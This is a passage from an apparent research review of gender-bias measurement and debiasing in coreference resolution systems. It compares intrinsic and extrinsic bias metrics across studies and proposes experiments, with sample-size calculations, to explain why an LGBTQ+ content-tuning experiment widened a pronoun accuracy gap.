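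*Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (Dawkins, 2021) tests for bias in sentences with no gendered words, such as "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful." Here "they" refers to the nurse, and the sentence matches the stereotypes that nurses are women and that people describe women by their looks. Swapping the doctor and the nurse produces a sentence that contradicts these stereotypes. SoWinoBias has 4,096 sentences of each type.

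Dawkins trained a neural coreference system with ordinary GloVe word vectors and with four versions from which researchers had removed gender information in different ways. Each system learned from OntoNotes, alone or with a gender-swapped copy. A negative gap means the system did better on sentences that contradict a stereotype than on sentences that match one.

| Word vectors | WinoBias gap: original data | WinoBias gap: with swapped copy | SoWinoBias gap: original data | SoWinoBias gap: with swapped copy |
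|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 29.0 | 8.0 | 17.4 | 6.4 |
| Hard-GloVe | 7.4 | 2.1 | 14.3 | 27.0 |
| GN-GloVe | 2.3 | −7.0 | 18.3 | 2.4 |
| RAN-GloVe | 19.6 | −3.7 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| INLP-GloVe | 10.0 | 7.1 | 22.4 | 8.3 |

With Hard-GloVe and the swapped copy, the system had almost no stereotype gap on WinoBias but the largest gap of all on SoWinoBias. Someone who ran only WinoBias would have judged this the most successful treatment. The SoWinoBias gap was wider than with Hard-GloVe alone because nearly all the improvement went to sentences that match stereotypes. Accuracy on those sentences rose from 63.6% to 77.1%, while accuracy on sentences that contradict stereotypes rose only from 49.2% to 50.1%.

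The swapped copy narrowed the SoWinoBias gap for four of the five sets of vectors, all except Hard-GloVe, although only by 0.2 points for RAN-GloVe. Dawkins gives one result for each combination, so chance may have contributed to these differences. The test also uses only adjectives associated with women, so it cannot show whether a system links "beautiful" to nurses or favours nurses over doctors whatever the adjective.

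### Recent work on large models

Newer studies of debiasing confirm that well-chosen text can have the wrong effect, but they seldom test coreference. In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) suggest that one reason is that coreference tests may no longer reveal models' biases as models get better at the task. Their method, BiasUnlearn, makes stereotyped sentences less likely while keeping sentences that contradict stereotypes likely. They tested it mainly with StereoSet, which measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its opposite. A score of 50 means no preference.

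For comparison, they also trained models in the usual way on sentences that contradict stereotypes about gender, occupation, race and religion. GPT2-Large's overall score improved from 64.3 to 52.6, but its gender score rose from 65.3 to 67.1. The same training lowered the gender scores of the other three models, with the largest drop in Mistral-7B, from 69.8 to 52.0. With only 497 gender examples in the test, a rise of 1.8 points could easily be due to chance. Gender examples were also only about 12% of the training set, which may have been too few to affect GPT2-Large reliably.

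Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Acmite*, report a more consistent failure. They compared their own method with five others on Phi-4-mini, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. One of the five other methods, SynDebias, trains a model on synthetic examples written to reduce bias. It made all three models more stereotyped about gender on both StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, a similar test. Llama's StereoSet score rose the most, from 70.7 to 74.4. However, SynDebias reduced Llama's bias on questions about people whose gender should not affect the answer.

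Lan and colleagues argue that training on particular biased sentences makes a method sensitive to wording, because the same stereotype can take many forms. As in the missing-signal explanation, a model may learn from the examples without applying what it learned to other sentences. Acmite instead uses general descriptions of stereotypes and trains the model to respond the same way whether or not it has just read one. It lowered Llama's StereoSet score to 68.1, still far from the ideal score of 50.

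Neither study shows how these methods affect a model's ability to work out whom "she" refers to, and different measures of gender bias can disagree. Lan and colleagues found that, before any debiasing, Qwen3 showed almost no gender bias when answering ambiguous questions but preferred the stereotyped sentence in 67.5% of StereoSet's gender examples.

### How well the explanation fits

The strongest support comes from comparing BUG with the 2022 experiment by Felkner and colleagues. At about 31 words per sentence, the BUG training set contains roughly 900,000 words, and training on it narrowed the difference between masculine and feminine pronouns by 4.4 points. Felkner and colleagues used nearly 2.9 million tweets or 90,000 articles, and the difference widened by about 1.1 points on average. The amount of text mattered less than whether training on it rewarded the right links, although the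 two experiments used different tests and neither paper reported how much its results vary between training runs.

The explanation fails as a general account of debiasing, because dropout reduced stereotyping with ordinary Wikipedia text, and swapped plain text reduced it without any information about reference. It could still hold as a narrower claim about the accuracy of "she" compared with "he". None of the plain-text experiments with swapping or dropout reported that difference in a finished coreference system, so they neither confirm nor refute the narrower claim.

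Even then, it accounts for only half of the 2022 result. Tuning on text with no useful signal should leave the gap unchanged, apart from random changes in either direction, but the ratio fell in seven comparisons and rose in none. If those falls were due to more than chance or a mismatch with the untuned systems, something in the tuning made "she" harder to resolve relative to "he", which a lack of useful examples cannot explain.

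## What survives between the language model and the finished system

In the 2022 experiment, each encoder was trained again after content tuning, on OntoNotes, before its gender gap was measured. This second stage could explain the missing improvement in two ways. A less biased language model does not necessarily make a less biased coreference system, especially when the two measurements concern different biases. Alternatively, content tuning may have helped, but training on OntoNotes erased the benefit.

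### Bias in word vectors and bias in the task

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested an assumption behind much debiasing research, that lowering intrinsic bias also lowers extrinsic bias. They used static word vectors, an older kind in which a word has the same numbers in every sentence. Their intrinsic measure was the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares the directions of vectors. For a word w, let

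s(w) = average cos(w, a) − average cos(w, b)

where a stands for male words such as "brother" and b for female ones such as "sister". The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The bias score is then

WEAT = (average s over career words − average s over family words) ÷ standard deviation of s

A positive score means that career words lie closer to the male words than family words do.

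The researchers reduced the bias in some vectors and increased it in others to obtain many different levels. In some runs they removed up to 5% of the training text, taking out sentences that either matched stereotypes or contradicted them. In others they moved the finished vectors closer together or farther apart. They then trained the 2017 coreference system of Lee and colleagues on OntoNotes with each set of vectors, keeping the vectors fixed, and tested it on WinoBias.

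The results depended on how the vectors were made. WEAT correlated moderately with the stereotype gap when the vectors came from word2vec, but there was no significant correlation with fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling. In a second task, detecting hate speech, most correlations were absent or negative. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suspect that the fragments explain the fastText result, because changing one word affects every other word that shares its fragments. BERT also splits words into pieces, so they thought the relationship might be even less clear in similar models.

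Mismatched word lists seem to explain part of the weak correlation. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison, but calculated WEAT with words from the coreference and hate speech tests. Correlations with bias on WinoBias were now moderate to high, while those for hate speech remained close to zero. Even with matched words, systems whose vectors had a WEAT score of 0, meaning no measured bias, still had a stereotype gap of about 10 F1 points.

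### Comparisons between language models

Studies of newer models, whose vectors depend on the whole sentence, have mostly found weak relationships between intrinsic measures of bias, taken on the language model, and extrinsic ones, taken on the finished system. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared 19 such models and found that the two kinds of measure do not necessarily correlate, even after correcting for mismatches between them. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle and colleagues, 2022) found "no tangible evidence" of a relationship. It also found that many bias measures are incompatible with one another, because the results depend heavily on the choice of sentence templates and words. If two intrinsic tests rank models differently, at least one will be a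 poor guide to bias in any given task.

In *The Gaps between Pre-train and Downstream Settings in Bias Evaluation and Debiasing*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin (2024) asked whether the method of adapting a model to a task makes a difference. They measured gender bias in eight small language models (61 to 256 million parameters) with three intrinsic tests, then fine-tuned each model on OntoNotes and measured its bias on WinoBias. For comparison, they left the models' parameters unchanged and put 16 worked examples of the task in the prompt.

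| Intrinsic test | Correlation with WinoBias bias after fine-tuning | Correlation with WinoBias bias after prompting |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| StereoSet | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Multilingual Bias Evaluation | 0.12 | 0.31 |

Kaneko and colleagues conclude that intrinsic bias predicts task bias better when the parameters stay the same. Prompting also gave higher correlations in the two other tasks they tried. But a correlation across eight models must exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant, and all of these fall well short. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it would be if each correlation used different models, because they all use the same eight.

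Kaneko and colleagues also compared the models' internal states on OntoNotes text before and after debiasing. The average cosine similarity was 0.61 after fine-tuning with CDA and 0.87 after adding an instruction to avoid stereotypes, so fine-tuning changed the states more. However, this comparison measures only the change from debiasing, and task training may have changed the states by a different amount.

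### Large models and prompts

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, report the opposite of the usual finding. In Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral models, they found correlations of at least 0.94 between gender bias before and after prompting. For each occupation in WinoBias, they calculated

b(o) = % of "he" sentences in which the model picks o − % of "she" sentences in which it picks o

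The first test let a model continue a sentence without instructions and recorded which occupation it favoured. The second posed the same question in multiple-choice form, with or without worked examples. The results correlated at 0.94 or more, so the occupations a model associated most strongly with men in the first test were almost always the same ones in the second.

This conflicts less with the weaker correlations than it seems to. Kaneko and colleagues tested whether the more biased of eight models were also more biased in the task, whereas Sivakumar and colleagues compared 40 occupations within one model. Sivakumar and colleagues used the same sentences and the same measure on both sides of the comparison, and the model's parameters never changed. They chose a single measure because they think mismatched measures may have hidden real relationships in earlier work. But two such similar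 tests of one unchanged model would be expected to agree.

The gender gap can also change a lot even when the correlation is high. If every b(o) were halved, the correlation between the old and new values would be exactly 1. On sentences with only one grammatically possible answer, Llama 3 8B identified the right person 88.2% of the time for male pronouns and 73.0% for female ones when it continued the text, compared with 96.3% and 93.6% in the multiple-choice version without examples. The gap shrank from 15.1 points to 2.6, yet the correlation between the two sets of occupational biases was 0.98.

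Sivakumar and colleagues also compared two models before and after instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. This training changes the parameters, but occupational biases before and after it correlated at 0.99 in Mistral and 0.98 in Falcon. The accuracy gap between male and female pronouns grew from 9.7 to 13.3 points in Mistral and shrank from 7.8 to 6.4 in Falcon. A model's gender gap can therefore grow or shrink with further training while its occupational stereotypes stay almost intact.

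### Two different biases in the 2022 experiment

The studies above compare gender bias in the language model with gender bias in the finished system, and even then the relationship depends on the choice of words and sentences. The 2022 experiment compared two things that are much less alike, an encoder's preference for straight couples and a finished system's accuracy on "she" and "he".

A rough check using the published figures gives a correlation of −0.40 between the change in preference for straight couples and the change in the GAP ratio over the eight comparisons. The ratio tended to hold up better where the preference fell more, as one would expect if the benefit carried over. But the correlation is far from significant, and it depends almost entirely on BERT-base tuned on news, the one system whose ratio did not fall. Without that system, the correlation is −0.05.

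A weak relationship between bias in the language model and bias in the coreference system would explain why debiasing succeeded on one test but not the other. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reviews similar cases, in which a model's intrinsic score changed but its behaviour in a task did not. A weak relationship would not explain why the gender gap grew, since an unrelated change should not affect it.

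### Gender information inside a coreference system

*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) gives the most detailed account of what happens inside a coreference system during debiasing. Orgad et al. debiased the OntoNotes training data and then examined the encoder, whereas the usual approach is to debias the language model and then measure the effect on the task.

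Researchers trained coreference systems with a RoBERTa encoder on four versions of OntoNotes: the original, one with names replaced by neutral codes (anonymization), one with a gender-swapped copy added, and one with both changes. They trained ten systems on each version, using different seeds, and measured the stereotype gap on all of WinoBias, combining the sentences that can be resolved by grammar with those that require knowledge of the world.

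A probe, a small classifier that predicts one property from a model's vectors, measured how much gender information each encoder held. It received the vector of an occupation word, such as "physician" or "secretary", from a WinoBias sentence with the pronouns hidden, and predicted whether the occupation is stereotypically male or female. The probe could separate the vectors only with a linear boundary, which limited its ability to extract information that was not readily available in them.

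A probe's final accuracy can be misleading, because a probe trained on enough examples may memorize the answers. Orgad and colleagues therefore measured how quickly the probe learned. They trained it on 2% of the data and tested it on examples it had not yet seen, then repeated this with 3%, 4.4% and so on up to the full set. They also ordered the data so that new occupations kept appearing, so the probe could not succeed just by remembering earlier ones.

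The score comes from information theory. If the probe gives probability p to the correct label, recording that label takes −log₂ p bits. A fair guess between two labels costs 1 bit, and a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. For n labels,

Compression = n ÷ total number of bits

A probe that learns nothing needs about n bits to encode n labels and has a compression of 1. If 1,000 labels take 500 bits, the compression is 2. Higher values mean gender is easier to extract from the vectors.

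Orgad and colleagues then froze each encoder, discarded the scoring layer and trained a new one on the original OntoNotes. If debiasing had changed only the old scoring layer, the stereotype gap should have returned in full.

| Training data | Compression | Stereotype gap | Stereotype gap after retraining the scoring layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.98 | 6.63 | 6.07 |
| Anonymized | 2.07 | 7.26 | 7.42 |
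| With swapped copy | 1.50 | 2.30 | 3.67 |
| Anonymized, with swapped copy | 1.54 | 2.42 | 2.86 |

Swapping cut the gap by 4.33 points, and after retraining the gap was still 2.40 points smaller than in the untreated system. Slightly more than half of the benefit was therefore in the encoder, and the rest depended on the scoring layer. With both treatments, about three quarters of the benefit remained after retraining. Neither treatment lowered F1 on OntoNotes itself, which rose from 76.4 to 77.2.

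Anonymization alone is a small example of failed debiasing. It slightly raised the amount of extractable gender information, and the stereotype gap was 7.26 points, compared with 6.63 without treatment. Orgad and colleagues conclude that anonymization made the encoder more biased and that retraining revealed this. The evidence is weak, because retraining barely changed the gap with anonymization, from 7.26 to 7.42 points. The difference from the untreated system became statistically significant mainly because the untreated system's gap fell to 6.07. Zhao and colleagues had found that, in an older system, anonymization narrowed the gap on the harder WinoBias sentences from 26.6 to 21.3 points but widened it on the easier ones from 13.5 to 16.1.

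Compression correlated strongly with the stereotype gap, with an R² of 0.82 before retraining and 0.71 afterwards. An intrinsic measure based on WEAT correlated much more weakly, with an R² of 0.25 before retraining and 0.005 afterwards. The compression result is direct evidence against any general claim that intrinsic bias has nothing to do with coreference.

The R² of 0.82 mostly reflects the fact that swapping changed both compression and the gap. Of the forty systems, those trained without swapping have compression near 2.0 and a large gap, while those trained with it have compression near 1.5 and a small gap. Judging by the published averages and spreads, this difference would produce an R² of about 0.77 even if compression and the gap were unrelated within each group. The retraining experiment is stronger evidence that the encoder matters, because the new scoring layers all learned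 from the same data and still produced different gaps.

The probe also measured the same kind of bias as the extrinsic test, using the same sentences. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) tested how much this matters in the other task that Orgad and colleagues studied, predicting people's occupations from biographies. When the probe used WinoBias sentences instead of the biographies, R² fell to 0.025. The first explanation therefore applies more narrowly. Intrinsic bias can predict bias in coreference when both tests concern occupational stereotypes, but this is no reason to expect an encoder with less bias against queer people to resolve "she" more accurately.

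### Relearning during task training

The second explanation is that even if content tuning had made an encoder treat men and women more equally, later training on OntoNotes could have reversed this. Zhao and colleagues found a gender imbalance across all the kinds of text in OntoNotes, and a system that trains on it gets at least four examples of men for every one of women.

Training RoBERTa on coreference made gender much easier for a probe to extract. Before this training, compression was 0.96, meaning that the probe did slightly worse than guessing at the stereotypical gender of unfamiliar occupations. After training on the original OntoNotes, compression was 1.98. Some of the information was probably present earlier in a form that the simple probe could not use. The increase is unsurprising because matching "she" with a woman is so often correct in coreference.

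Webster and colleagues followed this process step by step in a different task, judging how similar two sentences are. They paired "A man is walking" with "A nurse is walking", then replaced "man" with "woman". A model without gender associations should give both pairs the same score. They correlated the difference in scores with the share of women in each occupation. After full training, the correlation was 0.56 for the original BERT-large, 0.43 for the version with more dropout and 0.06 for the version trained with CDA, although the last figure varied widely between runs.

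At the start of task training, the correlation was low in all three models. In the original BERT, it rose with accuracy as the model acquired gender associations while learning the task. The two treated models trained on the same unbalanced data, but their correlations stayed lower throughout. Pretraining had made them somewhat resistant to acquiring these associations, which is evidence that task training doesn't always erase earlier debiasing.

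Webster and colleagues also froze more and more of each encoder's layers, starting from the lowest, until only the last of the 24 could change. The CDA model had the lowest correlations and was as accurate as the original no matter how many layers they froze. In the dropout model, freezing more than 16 layers reduced the correlation further but also began to reduce accuracy.

These results may not apply to the 2022 tuning. The CDA model learned from swapped text during a full pretraining run of one million steps, while Felkner and colleagues added only one pass through a much smaller collection, and a brief change may be easier to undo. The similarity task also differs from coreference, and when Webster and colleagues tested coreference, they kept the encoder frozen.

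### Frozen and fully trained encoders

A simplified example shows why freezing the encoder matters. Suppose the encoder represents the association between "nurse" and women with strength a, and the scoring layer gives it weight w, so the association adds a × w to a link's score. If debiasing reduces a to exactly 0 and the encoder stays frozen, the association adds 0 whatever weight the scoring layer learns.

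If debiasing only lowers a from 1 to 0.2, the scoring layer can restore the original effect with a weight five times as large, though it may not reach that weight in a limited amount of training. Freezing the encoder preserves the change in its vectors, but the scoring layer can still use whatever gender information remains. If the whole encoder is trained too, as in the 2022 experiment, a itself can increase again.

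The scoring layer can also hide bias that remains in the encoder. In the biography task, Orgad and colleagues trained a classifier on equal numbers of men's and women's biographies for each occupation. The correlation between its gender differences and the share of women in each occupation fell from 0.76 to 0.32. When they froze the encoder and retrained the final layer on the original biographies, the correlation rose to 0.70, so almost all the improvement had been in the final layer.

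Freezing does not reliably preserve an improvement. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Jin, Barbieri and colleagues debiased encoders on one collection of text and then trained them on another, with and without freezing. In one hate speech experiment, freezing raised accuracy on harmless news sentences that mention social groups from 75.3% to 84.5%. When the two collections were swapped, freezing lowered accuracy from 81.2% to 64.6%. It also made a toxic language detector much more likely to flag harmless posts in African American English. Jin and colleagues suggest that a model with less freedom to adapt may rely on simple but misleading clues.

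### Debiasing before the task

Jin and colleagues also ran the experiment most similar to the one from 2022. They first trained RoBERTa to predict occupations from biographies, then trained the whole encoder on OntoNotes with a new scoring layer. In one version, the first stage included adversarial debiasing, in which a second classifier learned to detect gender from the encoder's vectors while the encoder learned to make it fail. Unlike Felkner and colleagues, they included a control encoder trained on the same biographies without debiasing.

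| Training before OntoNotes | Stereotype gap on WinoBias | OntoNotes F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.04 ± 0.5 | 76.53 |
| Biographies | 10.54 ± 0.7 | 76.65 |
| Biographies, with debiasing | 9.27 ± 1.4 | 76.34 |

The stereotyping gap was 8.04 points without the first stage and 9.27 with a debiased first stage. The control shows that training on biographies, not debiasing, caused the increase. Debiasing may have removed part of it, but this is less certain because the ranges for the two biography versions overlap. Adding hate speech and toxic language data to the first stage gave similar results, with gaps of 9.91 without debiasing and 8.67 with it. Another variant reached 4.93, but five of its six runs failed, so that figure comes from a single run.

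An extra stage of training can therefore widen a bias without reducing accuracy on OntoNotes. The same thing could have happened in 2022, but biographies are a special case because gender is a useful clue to a person's occupation. Learning to predict occupations probably strengthens the associations that WinoBias measures, whereas predicting hidden words in news and tweets doesn't reward them as directly. The experiment also measured the stereotype gap and did not compare accuracy on "she" and "he".

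In the hate speech tasks, debiasing the model before training it on the task usually did help. Jin and colleagues found a possible reason. After successful debiasing, words such as "Muslim" had little influence on the model's answers, and the training signals that would have changed that influence were also small, so later training had little tendency to restore it, at least at first.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, found that reducing bias in a pretrained model may not improve its behaviour after fine-tuning, and that careful selection of the fine-tuning data is more promising. This agrees with the coreference results, where swapping the genders in OntoNotes removed about two thirds of RoBERTa's stereotype gap. But Steed and colleagues also found that simple changes to how often words occur together in the fine-tuning data had no effect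 on pretrained models, so task data does not completely replace what a model has already learned.

### Why overwriting alone would not widen the gap

Suppose a coreference system has a gender gap of g without content tuning. Let d be the change that content tuning would cause if task training preserved it completely, and let λ be the share that survives, between 0 and 1. Then

Final gap = g + λd

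If content tuning helps, d is negative. If task training then erases all of that benefit, λ is 0 and the gap returns to g. If some of the benefit survives, the gap is smaller than g. No value of λ between 0 and 1 makes the gap larger than g.

In the 2022 experiment, the estimated gap grew by 1.1 points on average. If that growth was real, content tuning either widened the gap directly or changed the encoder in a way that made the later training less effective for "she". Overwriting can explain why an improvement disappeared, but the published results contain no evidence of an earlier improvement. Felkner and colleagues did not measure how well their encoders handled feminine pronouns before training them on OntoNotes.

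Content tuning could affect the two genders unequally because language models may represent them differently. Van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022), in *The Birth of Bias*, trained a small language model on about 90 million words of Wikipedia and examined its word vectors as it learned. Much of the gender information became concentrated in a single dimension of the vectors. That dimension mainly separated feminine words from all others, while information about masculine words was spread across the other dimensions.

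When the researchers removed the strongest gender direction from the finished model's vectors, the female bias of words such as "nurse" fell sharply, but the average male bias of words such as "engineer" rose. Both had fallen substantially only after several more steps. In a sentence similarity test, the first step reduced male bias more than female bias, and the researchers could not satisfactorily explain why. Their model was much smaller than BERT and older in design, and they did not test coreference. Still, a partial change to a model's gender information can reduce bias toward one gender while increasing bias toward the other, and the effect on the vectors may not match the effect on the task.

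Another possibility is that content tuning slightly damages an encoder's handling of both pronouns, and training on OntoNotes, which has many more masculine examples, then repairs "he" more fully than "she". Suppose the damage is 4 points for each pronoun, and each batch of examples halves what remains. After one feminine batch and four masculine batches, 2 points of damage remain for "she" and 0.25 for "he". The gap is then 1.75 points wider than before, even though the tuning text treated both pronouns alike.

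Incomplete repair explains the results for BERT-base tuned on tweets well, since nearly all of that model's estimated loss was on feminine pronouns. It does not explain the results for SpanBERT-large tuned on news, because that model seems to have improved on masculine pronouns. Incomplete repair cannot make a system better at those pronouns than it was without content tuning.

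## Experiments that would separate the explanations

Five explanations for the 2022 result remain open:

- Chance: the gap only appeared to widen.
- Degradation: content tuning slightly weakened the models in general, which did most harm on the hardest passages, and more of those are feminine.
- Missing signal: the LGBTQ+ text contained almost nothing that teaches a model whom "she" refers to.
- No carry-over: the language models became less biased in ways that coreference does not use.
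- Overwriting: content tuning helped with "she", but training on OntoNotes erased the benefit.

The table shows what each one predicts for seven experiments. "Gap" means the finished system's gender gap.

| Experiment | Chance | Degradation | Missing signal | No carry-over | Overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Many paired seeds | Average change near zero | Gap widens, accuracy falls | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero, or gap slightly narrower |
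| 2. Ordinary news and tweets | All texts give the same gap as no tuning | Ordinary text widens the gap just as much | No text changes the gap | No text changes the gap | LGBTQ+ text helps the encoder, but the gap hardly changes |
| 3. Different pronoun balance | No trend | Gap wider at every balance | Gap narrows only if the text rewards finding the right person | Encoder changes, gap does not | Encoder improves, gap hardly changes |
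| 4. Gender-swapped OntoNotes | Content tuning makes no difference | Content tuning widens the gap with either version | Content tuning makes no difference | Content tuning makes no difference | Content tuning narrows the gap with the swapped version |
| 5. Reweighted GAP and stereotype tests | No consistent direction | Widening shrinks on passages of equal difficulty | No change | No change | Little change |
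| 6. Probes before and after task training | No consistent change | Encoder worse on both pronouns | Encoder never gets better at "she" | Encoder stays less biased, gap unchanged | Encoder better at "she" before task training but not after |
| 7. "They" and neopronouns | No consistent change | Largest losses on these pronouns | Gains only where the text has useful examples | Language model gains, coreference does not | Gains disappear during task training |

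Chance can be true alongside most of the other explanations. It would explain why the disparity appeared to widen in 2022, while missing signal, no carry-over and overwriting would explain why it did not improve.

### How many passages and how many seeds

The coin-toss method used earlier for GAP also gives the number of passages a new experiment needs. Let D be the share of passages that one system gets right and the other gets wrong, and let δ be the true change in the difference between masculine and feminine accuracy. For an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual level of significance, δ must be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for the 80%). The number of passages needed for each gender is then

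n = 2.8² × 2D ÷ δ²

With D at 6%, detecting a change of two percentage points takes about 2,400 passages per gender, and detecting a change of one point takes about 9,400. The GAP test set has 1,000 per gender, which gives about a 45% chance of detecting a two-point change and about a 15% chance of detecting a one-point change.

The systems in the 2022 experiment were not trained on GAP, so researchers could test them on all 4,454 of its passages. That is about 2,200 per gender, nearly enough to detect a two-point change. Detecting a one-point change would require thousands of new passages.

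These figures ignore the differences between training runs. Suppose researchers train S pairs of systems, each with one tuned and one untuned member. Let L be the part of D that recurs whatever the seed, because tuning really does make certain passages easier or harder. Let v be the variance, from pair to pair, of the change in the gap itself. Then, roughly,

SE² = 2L/n + 2(D − L)/(nS) + v/S

Only the last two terms shrink as S grows. The next table gives the smallest change, in percentage points, that an experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting if half of the 6% disagreement recurs and the gap has a standard deviation of one point between runs of the same system.

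| Pairs of training runs | 1,000 passages per gender | 2,400 per gender | 9,400 per gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Unlimited | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

Detecting a small change in the gender gap requires both a large test set and several pairs of training runs with different seeds. With 1,000 passages per gender, a study would usually miss a one-point change even with unlimited runs, and a large test set would not make up for having only one pair of runs. The gap widened by about 1.1 points on average in 2022, so reliably confirming that change would take something like 25 pairs of runs and 9,400 passages per gender.

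### Repeating the training with paired seeds

The first experiment repeats the 2022 comparison with enough training runs to measure chance variation. It could start from the 25 copies of BERT-base that Sellam and colleagues released. Researchers would tune one version of each copy on LGBTQ+ text and leave another untuned, then train both on OntoNotes with the same five seeds. This would produce 250 coreference systems for each collection of text. Researchers could then use the Multi-Bootstrap to estimate the average change and its uncertainty.

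A new experiment would have to train both versions on OntoNotes with the same code and settings. The untuned GAP scores in 2022 seem to have come from the developers' released checkpoints instead.

These experiments would take a manageable amount of compute. Sellam and colleagues report 20 GPU-hours of coreference training for each pretrained model, with the encoders frozen. Training the whole encoder, as in 2022, would take longer.

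SpanBERT is harder to study this way because its developers released only one version of each size. Researchers could vary the seeds for content tuning and task training, but the results would apply only to the released models. This limitation matters because two of the three largest falls in 2022 were in SpanBERT.

If the gap widened consistently, chance alone would not explain it. An average change close to zero, with a narrow margin of error, would be evidence against degradation but could not distinguish among the other four explanations.

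### Ordinary news, ordinary tweets and pronoun counts

The second experiment adds the control the 2022 study lacked. For each encoder, researchers would compare five versions: one untuned, one tuned on LGBTQ+ news, one on LGBTQ+ tweets, one on ordinary news, and one on ordinary tweets.

The collections should contain the same number of words, since articles and tweets vary in length. The ordinary news should come from the same outlets and months. Matching by month matters for the larger 2023 collection because a fault at Media Cloud left it without news from January to May 2022, as Felkner and colleagues explain. The ordinary tweets should also come from hashtag searches, preferably about other political disputes. Otherwise the comparison would not separate the effect of LGBTQ+ subject matter from the effect of online campaigning style.

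Ordinary text is unlikely to contain much LGBTQ+ content by accident. Trhlik and colleagues found that LGBTQ+ terms made up only 0.022% of their reconstruction of BERT's training text, and a keyword filter could remove most of them.

The third experiment begins by counting "he", "she" and "they" in each collection, which requires no training. Researchers should also estimate how many sentences mention both a man and a woman, because predicting a hidden pronoun in these sentences can require working out whom it refers to.

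Researchers could make versions of the same text in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the gendered pronouns are feminine. Swapping all the gendered words in selected passages changes the balance without removing the text's LGBTQ+ content. For example, "my sister and her wife" becomes "my brother and his husband". A second set of versions would keep the pronouns balanced but vary the share of passages that mention both a man and a woman.

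If the gap depended only on the balance of pronouns in the fine-tuning data, exposure to "she" would matter in itself. If the gap narrowed only as the mixed passages became more common, that would be good evidence that the data had lacked a necessary training signal.

This experiment needs many training runs, so a pilot on a small model would help. The model that Trhlik and colleagues used takes about 30 GPU-hours to train, compared with more than 500 for BERT. It is too weak for a full coreference test, but it could show which versions of the text change the language model enough to justify a larger experiment.

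### Crossing content tuning with gender-swapped OntoNotes

The fourth experiment tests whether coreference training on OntoNotes overwrites the debiasing. Researchers would train tuned and untuned encoders on either the original OntoNotes or OntoNotes plus a gender-swapped copy. The copy doubles the amount of training, so the original version should contain every document twice to match.

If G is the gender gap, the quantity of interest is

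I = (G tuned − G untuned, with swapped OntoNotes) − (G tuned − G untuned, with original OntoNotes)

The chance, missing-signal and no-carry-over explanations all predict that I is close to zero, while overwriting predicts a negative value. For example, content tuning might leave a gap of 4 points unchanged after training on the original OntoNotes but reduce a gap of 3 points to 1.5 after training on the balanced version, which would make I equal to −1.5.

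A negative value does not by itself establish overwriting, because incomplete repair, in which OntoNotes training restores "he" more fully than "she", could also produce one. For example, tuning might widen the gap from 4 points to 5 with the original data and leave it at 3 with the balanced data, making I equal to −1. Researchers therefore need to check the first bracket separately. Overwriting requires the tuned system to have a smaller gap than the untuned one after balanced training, whereas incomplete repair predicts no difference.

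This comparison involves four systems and needs twice as many passages if the errors in the two brackets are independent. At 6% disagreement, detecting a value of two points would take about 4,700 passages per gender.

### Rescoring the same systems on other tests

The fifth experiment needs no new training if the systems from the first are available. Researchers would score them on ordinary GAP, reweighted GAP, gender-swapped fiction, WinoBias and Winogender.

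Reweighting makes GAP fairer but less precise. Kocijan and colleagues drop passages with no correct name, about 10% of the test set, which leaves roughly 900 per gender. Unequal weights reduce the effective number further:

Effective number = (Σw)² ÷ Σw²

If half of the 900 passages had a weight of 1.5 and half had 0.5, they would be only as informative as 720 equally weighted passages. Discarding passages would lose even more information, since balancing just the number of names, or just the distance to the correct name, would cut GAP to 75% of its size.

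A more direct test of degradation would compare masculine and feminine passages of equal difficulty. Researchers could measure each passage's difficulty by counting how many of a separate set of untuned systems resolve it correctly. If degradation is the cause, tuning should lower accuracy equally for both genders at each level of difficulty. If accuracy still falls more on feminine passages, degradation is not a sufficient explanation.

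The stereotype tests could reveal an effect that GAP misses, such as a weaker association between "nurse" and "she".

New test passages would need to control more than names and pronouns. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) gave language models sentences such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" and measured how much the store shifted the odds of "she" compared with "he" as the next word. On average, the shift was 81% as large as when the person shopped there. Anyone swapping the genders of a man and a woman in a passage would therefore need to keep such details the same, because even a shop in the background could change the result.

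### Looking inside the encoder

The sixth experiment would examine each encoder as released, after content tuning, and then after training on OntoNotes. One measure could be the probe that Orgad and colleagues used to test how easily the stereotypical gender of occupations can be extracted. The probe might miss a change caused by content tuning, because pretrained RoBERTa's compression score of 0.96 was not far from the 0.83 of a RoBERTa with random parameters.

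To test whether the encoder helps resolve "she", a small scoring layer could be trained to choose between two names, using equal numbers of masculine and feminine examples and keeping the encoder frozen. Using names instead of occupations would keep occupational stereotypes from affecting the result. If the overwriting explanation is correct, content tuning should improve this probe's accuracy on "she", and later OntoNotes training should remove the improvement.

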